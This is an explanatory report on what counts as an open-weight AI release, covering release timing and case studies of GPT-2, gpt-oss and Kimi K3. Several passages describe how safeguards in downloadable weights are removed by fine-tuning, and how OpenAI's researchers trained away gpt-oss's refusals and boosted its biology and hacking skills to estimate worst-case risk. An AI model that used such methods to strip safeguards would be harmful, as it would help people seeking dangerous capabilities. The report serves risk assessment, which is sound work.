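# Frontier AI models with promised weights: what counts as an open release and why publication dates matter

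## What "open" means for an AI model, and the steps of a release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model without the developer's involvement. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, hold the models behind ChatGPT and Claude on servers they control, and customers send requests and get answers.

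Open-weight models account for a substantial share of AI use, though estimates vary widely. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many different models. The open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel counts only its own customers, so its figures probably reflect use by software developers more than use by everyone else. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives a lower estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open models account for 20% of usage and 4% of revenue.

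Developers increasingly launch a large model as a hosted service, call it open, and promise to publish the weights days, weeks or months later. The launch date is the day the developer announces the model or first offers it as a service, and the weights date is the day the public can first download the weights. Counting a model as open from its launch date instead of its weights date shortens the measured lag of open models behind closed ones. The choice of date also bears on which laws apply to the model during the waiting period between the two dates, and on what a government or a customer can do with it.

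### What the weights are, and what their holder can do

A language model is a very long calculation. A program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a fixed series of steps, and works out which fragment of text is likely to come next. It then repeats the calculation for each later fragment. The plan of the calculation is called the model's architecture. During training, the developer's computers start with random weights and adjust them over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions improve. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. Training produces a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing.

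Large open-weight models can be expensive to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes at one byte. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that the one-byte version needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers. The two-byte version needs eleven chips, or twelve for the longest inputs. They therefore separate availability from access: a developer may have published a model that most researchers cannot afford to run. Smaller models need much less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Many users of the biggest open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, and benefit from being able to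 choose which one.

Someone who uses a model through its developer's website or programming interface (API) has hosted access. The developer can see the requests, refuse them, close the account, and change or retire the model. It can do none of this to someone who runs their own copy of the weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A company can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set of examples, for a rare language or a specialised task. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, but they decide what customers may do with it. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal numbers as it runs, which an ordinary API does not allow. A local copy also stays as it was, whereas a scientist who publishes a finding about a hosted model may discover a year later that the developer has replaced it.

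The holder can also remove the safeguards. A hosted service usually has training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who ban abusive accounts. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and they are easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, reviews experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Other researchers fine-tuned a model on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge.

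Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a result in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But a user can still give the model the missing information at run time. Customers can also override safeguards on closed models through fine-tuning APIs. Tampering with the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware and skill, but only one capable team has to do it, because that team can post a version without the safeguards for everyone else.

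### Why publication cannot be undone

Nobody can recall weights once the public has them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where many developers post their models, can take the files down, which makes casual misuse harder, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep them, copy them and post them elsewhere. A company that finds a flaw in a model it runs on its own servers can fix it for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* states that determined attackers could fine-tune the company's open-weight models, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

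The developer also cannot tell who is running a copy or for what purpose, so it may never learn of misuse that it would have caught by monitoring a hosted service.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. The wait between the promise and the upload matters because the developer can still run more tests, repair the model, publish a weaker version, or break its promise. Uploading the weights ends all of these options, whereas launching a hosted service keeps them available because the company can switch the service off.

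A developer does not always choose the day its model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

### Competing meanings of "open"

In the loosest sense, an open model is one the public may use, even if only through the developer's website. Researchers generally count such hosted access as closed, and so does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

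In this report, a model is "open-weight" if its weights can be downloaded, whatever its licence, because the licence does not change who can physically hold a copy. The licence does change who can lawfully build a business on the model. Some developers let anyone do almost anything with the weights. Others forbid certain uses, bar users from training new models on the outputs, or require large users to negotiate a separate agreement. Meta's Llama models come with restrictions of this kind.

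"Open-source AI" is stricter. The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and that the programmer supplies the source code needed to do so. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition for software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It keeps the same four freedoms and asks what a person would need in order to modify an AI system in earnest. The answer has three parts:

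- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The developer must supply the weights, the data information and the code on terms that preserve the four freedoms. Under the definition, even weights with the most generous licence count as "open source weights" only if they come with the data information and the code that produced them.

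The most disputed clause concerns the training data. Critics want all of it published, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model otherwise. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since the law often lets developers train on data they may not share. Medical records are the obvious example. The definition therefore requires developers to share the data they legally can, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. This compromise is reasonable for a hospital's model, but it leaves outsiders relying on the developer's description of the data they cannot see.

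Few well-known models met the standard when volunteers tested it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible legal terms. These results are not official, since the organisation does not certify models.

The extra components make possible some experiments that could not be done with the final weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes one such study of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot them. To do this, they needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved during training.

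### Scales in place of a yes-or-no label

In 2023, Solaiman proposed replacing the distinction between open and closed systems with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. As a release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study the system more, and the developer has less control over it. She also sorted what a developer might release into three categories: access to the model itself, material for judging its risks (such as evaluation results and information about the data), and material for replicating it (such as training code).

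Staged release fits awkwardly with the other five categories because it describes a process and they describe a state. Solaiman classifies each system by its original release method, but notes that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, might count as downloadable today. Any position on the gradient therefore needs a date. A model with promised weights belongs under hosted or API access until its developer uploads the weights, whatever the developer calls it.

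*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness from openness, which the gradient combines. Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developer has published, and openness is whether each part has a licence that permits free use. The framework lists 17 components and groups them into three cumulative classes. Class III, "Open Model", includes the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints. A release does not qualify for a class if any required component is missing or has a restrictive licence.

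The two schemes can classify the same model differently. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, is fully open on Solaiman's gradient, but White and colleagues call it "source-available" because its licence restricts some uses. They also note that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face carried no licence at all, so users have to guess what is allowed.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, adopted a non-binding *Vision on AI Openness* (G7, 2026) with four labels. "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" has the same parts under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except data that is legally or technically impossible to share. "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no exceptions.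 The ministers also asked anyone who calls a model open to name the available components.

The Open Source Initiative helped draft the G7 text, but everyday usage has not followed it. Gillin, writing for the technology press in November 2026, uses "open-weight" for any model with downloadable weights, and so do Tse and colleagues. Most writing therefore calls a model under a restrictive licence open-weight, while the G7 calls it "weights available" and the European Union's AI Act applies its own legal test. The G7 labels are clearer than common usage about promised weights. All four require that the weights and the code to run the model are already out, so a model whose weights are still to come qualifies for none of them.

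### The events inside one "release"

A developer can announce a model, open a hosted service, upload weights, attach a licence, publish a technical report and supply running code on six different days. Press coverage tends to call the first of these the release. Even when the parts are published together, they are stored in different places. For gpt-oss, OpenAI put the weights on Hugging Face, its reference code for running them on GitHub, and its instructions in a separate online guide. Running code can cause longer delays than one would expect. Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* notes that newer models depart from the standard architecture, and older software may be unable to load them.

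Suppose a company called Tern announces a model on 2 March. The same day, it posts impressive test scores, opens a chat website and an API, and describes the model as open, with weights to follow "this month". On 20 March it uploads the weights but forgets the licence. The licence appears on 22 March and forbids anyone to sell hosted access to the model. Because the architecture is new, the volunteers who maintain a popular program for running models have to add support for it, which they do on 27 March. Tern publishes its technical report on 15 April but never publishes its training code.

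On 3 March a newspaper can fairly report that Tern has released a model, and a programmer with an API key will agree. But a hospital that may not send records off-site can't use the model on them yet. On 21 March it has the files but no stated permission to use them. On 23 March its lawyers are satisfied, but its engineers can't run the model until 27 March. If the download date counts as the release, Tern's model became open-weight on 20 March, after a waiting period of 18 days. Under the G7's typology it became "Weights Available AI" a week later, when working code existed. It does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI on any of these dates.

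What outsiders can verify grows with each event:

| Event | What outsiders can check | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The wording of the promise, and whether it names a date | The test scores, and that the weights will come |
| Hosted launch | Answers, speed, price, refusals, and scores on tests run through the API | Which checkpoint is running, and whether filters alter the answers |
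| Upload of weights | File sizes, number of weights, and whether two people hold identical copies | That this is the checkpoint behind the hosted service |
| Licence text | Who may use the model, for what, and on what conditions | How a court would read untested terms |
| Running code | Scores on independent hardware, differences from the hosted model, and how easily the safeguards come off | How the developer trained the model |
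| Technical report | Whether the stated design and results match the published files | The account of the training data, unless the data and code are public too |

The order can vary, and a careful developer will publish the licence and working code along with the weights. Once the hosted version launches, anyone with an API key can rerun a public test on it. But the test covers the whole service, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide extra layers, such as content filters, that distort results about the model's performance. Someone has to run both versions to learn whether the model on the developer's servers behaves like the one the public can download.

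## OpenAI's delayed releases: GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published the weights of the full version on 5 November, 264 days later. Its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August 2025 after two postponements. OpenAI gave safety as a reason for both delays. The public could download smaller versions of GPT-2 during the wait, but no version of gpt-oss was available before its release.

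### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest of its four sizes had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent English. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest size, along with code for generating text and a technical paper. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code.

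In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, not to publish the rest. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI introduced the term "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models, in a May update that MIT Technology Review describes as a revision of the company's stance. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third size changed its mind. Full-size GPT-2 was therefore a closed model for half a year before OpenAI made anything like a promise to release its weights.

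| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect it |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months, and a model agreement for sharing weights with researchers |
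| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

OpenAI's first posts listed the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of figures are in use. The November date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI staged the release by model size because larger models write coherent text more reliably. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI could study how people used a small model before deciding whether to release a bigger one. Meanwhile, researchers could work on countermeasures and the public could get used to distrusting what it read. In May, OpenAI also judged that many groups were able to train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding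 it would have prevented little. This is an early use of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

### What the nine months produced

OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger GPT-2 models, either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect its text after someone had fine-tuned it.

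The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million model to the full model made it more inclined to publish the full model. It had already published the 774-million model, which showed a larger gain over the 355-million model.

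But the Middlebury team was able to fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. On a platform with a million human-written posts a day, a detector that misclassified just 1% of them would wrongly flag 10,000.

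OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. Its staff sorted potential abusers into unskilled individuals, people with moderate programming skills, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. They saw some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no working code. They attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement. The monitoring is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about states and organised criminals, who do not plan in public, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge.

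By the autumn, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. These replications weakened the case for waiting, whatever OpenAI's partners found. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. Solaiman and colleagues concluded in November that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could rebuild the model.

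Other developers had also released larger language models since August, so the last stage did little to restrict access to the capability. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Publicity, replication and who gets early access

Critics accused OpenAI of using GPT-2's alleged dangers to advertise it. The digital-rights group EFF did not say whether the company should have withheld the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without backing them up. The criticism has some merit, since OpenAI's February post listed misuses that the company could imagine, and most of the studies came afterwards. However, a former OpenAI intern who discussed the accusation of hype in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) had been shocked by the model's quality. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single plausible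 sentence, and now GPT-2 had written a whole story about English-speaking unicorns.

The delay also made the research harder to check. OpenAI reported record scores on several language tests, but until November only its chosen partners could run the full model outside the company. This was partly deliberate. The company expected its strategy to limit how many organisations would reproduce the model at first, and it did slow them for some months.

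The case for publication began with *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement. The online magazine The Gradient carried both an appeal to publish the model and a defence of withholding it. The defence, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, answers people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. It argues that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

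Another weakness is that the developer decides who gets early access, as OpenAI did when it chose its own partners for GPT-2. A researcher who publishes unflattering results may worry about losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early testers.

### gpt-oss: one promise and two postponements

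OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, according to ActuIA. It would be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI then aimed for June, but that month Altman moved the date back because the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reported. He did not present this first delay as a safety measure.

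The second delay came on 11 July, a week before the new date. Altman said the team needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. Gizmodo (2025) quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated".

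After a 25-day wait, OpenAI published two models on 5 August, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use.

### Attacking the model before release

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models usually estimated harm by checking whether the finished model refused dangerous requests. Refusals are a poor guide when anyone who downloads the weights can train them away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

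OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how close an attacker could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

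The team imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training system to further train a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely.

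The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general tests held up.

For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and gave it public and in-house sets of biology questions. In early experiments, it had trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in lab protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. So the team had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

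They compared the result with a version of o3 whose refusals had also been removed. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The table gives the outcome of the four main biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
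|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
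| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. After extra training and with its refusals removed, the model beat the expert baseline. Tests of the published version alone would not have shown this. On both tests of protocol errors, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts even after training on that skill.

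The one-point lead over o3 is fragile, because in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 has the top score on the tacit-knowledge test too. The paper's figures come from the near-final checkpoint and the model card's from the release version, so they are not exactly comparable.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access.

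The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a computer terminal with standard hacking tools and blocked websites that contained solutions. They tested it on unseen professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps.

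On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model improved by less than the margin of error and scored three points below o3 in the model card's figures. Neither model completed any of the simulated networks without help. Removing refusals didn't improve performance because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Most failures came from mismanaging time, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking itself.

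Wallace and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. They modelled the chance of solving a challenge at least once in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model which fails once often fails again in the same way. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a private copy of code for flaws, but would be easy to notice on a live system.

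OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without significantly advancing them, and that it was less capable than o3 overall. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### What the tests could not settle

The comparison was uneven because the team did not fine-tune the three Chinese models or give them web access. An attacker could do both, so the table probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them and makes the release look riskier than it was.

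Other limits could have hidden some of the model's potential. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small sets of training data, used simple tools, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had also taken a cruder measure, cutting several biology datasets by half. One result suggests that this made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They measure steps on which a weapons project might get stuck, but cannot establish whether a novice with the model would get through all of them in a laboratory.

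The most detailed outside assessment came from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It reviewed the method before the release and published its account in October, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

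OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table shows eight, because METR considers OpenAI to have only partly met an important one, which was to set clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 itself was below the High threshold.

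The missing thresholds matter because o3 was close to them. METR notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal no other test provided.

Marginal risk also depends on the date of the comparison. When SecureBio did its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest available open-weight model, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI had finished, and the company found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. These releases reduced the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High in this way, even if no single release appears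 to make much difference. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

OpenAI later relied on this result for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-classification models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. It did not repeat the worst-case tests. It decided that the earlier findings still applied because the new models had received no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is sensible for a small change to the same weights, but every limitation of the original test also applies to the new models.

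### Two ways to spend a delay

Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI evidence that it could not have got from laboratory tests. Programmers built writing aids and chatbots with the smaller models, students tried to copy the largest, and the company could adjust its plans at each step. OpenAI published both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day, so it had to learn what it could beforehand, with METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang as outside reviewers. Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, later wrote that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years. The 25 days between the July postponement and the release allowed more testing of the model but left little time for research on its social effects.

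The worst-case tests examined what a skilled attacker could do with the final weights, a danger that staged release handles badly. The Middlebury team had done something similar on a small scale when it fine-tuned GPT-2 for propaganda. Wallace and colleagues had far more computing power and OpenAI's best training methods, and they published the comparison with rival models. OpenAI had also given reasons for each stage of GPT-2's release, whereas Altman announced the two gpt-oss postponements in short posts, and OpenAI published details of the safety work only when it released the weights.

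The public was not using a hosted model labeled "open" during either delay, and OpenAI did not describe full-size GPT-2 as open while withholding it. But anyone who dates GPT-2 from its announcement in February 2019 counts a 1.5-billion-parameter model as open nine months too early, because the only version people could download then was 8% of that size.

Nobody could count gpt-oss as an open model before its weights were published, because customers had no hosted version to build on and journalists had no scores to report. When Altman promised the model in March, he gave no name, test scores or website where people could try it. OpenAI launched gpt-oss on the day it published the weights, so the waiting period was zero, although 127 days had passed since the promise. Like OpenAI, Z.ai cited safety work when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

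## Kimi K3: eleven days between launch and download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the date it had promised. Throughout the eleven days in between, it called K3 an open model, though the public could use it only as a service. Because Moonshot kept its promise, K3 is a favourable case for the view that a model can be called open before its weights are published. But the licence, which Moonshot had not published at launch, was stricter than the one for its earlier models.

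### From the launch to the upload

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), announced that the model was available through the company's website, its apps for office work and programming, and its API. It promised the full weights by 27 July, along with a technical report. Some accounts of the launch, including one by Tiny Core Studios (2026), carry the date 17 July.

Moonshot said it needed time to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers, so that K3 would run reliably on systems other than its own. This is plausible because K3 has a new architecture. Programs that run language models save time by storing their work on text they have already processed, and the usual way of doing this did not suit K3. Moonshot had written a replacement method for vLLM, a popular program for running models, and planned to publish it with the weights. Unlike OpenAI with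 GPT-2 and gpt-oss, Moonshot did not give safety as a reason for waiting.

Within hours of its launch, the hosted model led WebDev Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare the work of unnamed models, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot soon ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, though its API kept running.

Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page headed "Upcoming release", had a countdown to 27 July. It promised "Open weights, released right here on this page" and offered to email people when the files appeared. With 1 day, 20 hours and 49 minutes left, 230 people were waiting. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), a guide to the model's architecture, had its own countdown to midnight UTC. These pages made the promise easy to check, because anyone could look for the files when the countdown ended.

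Moonshot published the weights and a 47-page technical report on 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists the software released with them: fast code for the model's attention layers, a library for splitting the model across many chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale.

### What people called K3 before they could download it

Moonshot's launch post described K3 as "the world's first open 3T-class model", meaning a model with roughly three trillion parameters, but said the weights would be released later. Two days after the post, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) used the stricter term "open-source". K3 did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition then, and it still did not after the weights were published, because the licence restricts some commercial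 uses.

The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for using "open weight" in its own materials and not calling the licence open source. The launch post, however, mostly used plain "open", which readers could take to mean either.

Commentators also described K3's early results as victories for open models. genaiassembling called the WebDev Arena result the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on a blind coding test. When people voted in that test, K3 was a hosted service like its closed rivals. hfviewer titled its guide "inside the first open 3T-class model" before it had the checkpoint it needed to draw a full diagram of the architecture.

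Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, was more careful in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He ranked the leading developers by their best model and put Moonshot third, with the note "open weights*". Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights were already out, got the same note without the asterisk. Lambert wrote that much of his analysis assumed Moonshot would release K3's weights as promised, and that many of his conclusions would weaken if it never did.

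Yet the same article calls K3 "clearly the strongest open model ever released" and concludes that "frontier open-weight models are now real". genaiassembling reports that people quoted the second line repeatedly. Readers who saw only that quotation would not have known that the claim depended on a promise to release the weights.

Tiny Core Studios reported that Moonshot described K3 as open, but warned that the launch needed "one qualification". Moonshot's GitHub and Hugging Face pages had no K3 files, model card or confirmed licence, so developers could test the hosted model but could not inspect it or run it themselves.

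Even after the weights became available, sources gave different release dates for K3. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page, which compares companies that host the model, gives 16 July, while SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, gives 27 July. DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026), a hosting company's guide, lists both dates and identifies which one applies to the weights.

### What outsiders could check during the wait

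Independent scores for the hosted model appeared within days. Lambert reported that it came second on an index from Vals AI and third on one from Artificial Analysis, both companies that test models. These scores would apply to the weights only if Moonshot later published the same checkpoint.

Moonshot also disclosed enough about K3's design for outsiders to estimate some of the missing facts. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its weights are in sub-networks called experts. It uses 16 of its 896 main experts for each token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The total number of weights determines how much memory a host needs, and the number active for each token determines how much computing the host must do.

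The download size was fairly predictable. Moonshot had said K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and stored its weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each. That comes to 1.4 terabytes, and the actual download was 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot had also recommended running K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so a prospective host could tell it would be expensive.

The launch post did not give the number of active parameters. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives 50 billion, and The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* still gave that figure after the upload, perhaps from the same calculation. The correct number is 104 billion, because other parts of the model, including two shared experts, also process every token. A company that budgeted from the smaller figure would have expected about half the computing that K3 needs.

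Other questions had no answer until Moonshot released the weights and licence. A company could not train K3 further on private data or learn how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. A hosting business did not know whether it would need Moonshot's permission to offer K3.

Publication also let researchers examine K3's design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), first published two days before K3's launch, had predicted what share of a large model's layers would be able to look back over the whole text, with the rest carrying a running summary of fixed size. Its authors later read K3's configuration file and found that 24 of the model's 93 layers, or 26%, could look back over the whole text. This was just above the range they had predicted and close to the typical share in other models from 2026. They could not run the same test on a 2.4-trillion-parameter model previewed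 on 19 July, because its developer had not disclosed the layout.

### What arrived on 27 July

The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirmed that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and gave the number of active parameters as 104 billion. The model can take in about a million tokens at once. Its files take up far more space than those of earlier Kimi models. Willison's *13 posts tagged “kimi”* lists K2, released in July 2025, at about one terabyte, and K2.5, released in January 2026 in a more compact format, at 595 gigabytes.

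Few people can run K3 at home. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for serving many customers efficiently. At $25,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues used for Nvidia's H100, those chips would cost $1.6 million, not including the servers. A private user could manage with fewer chips.

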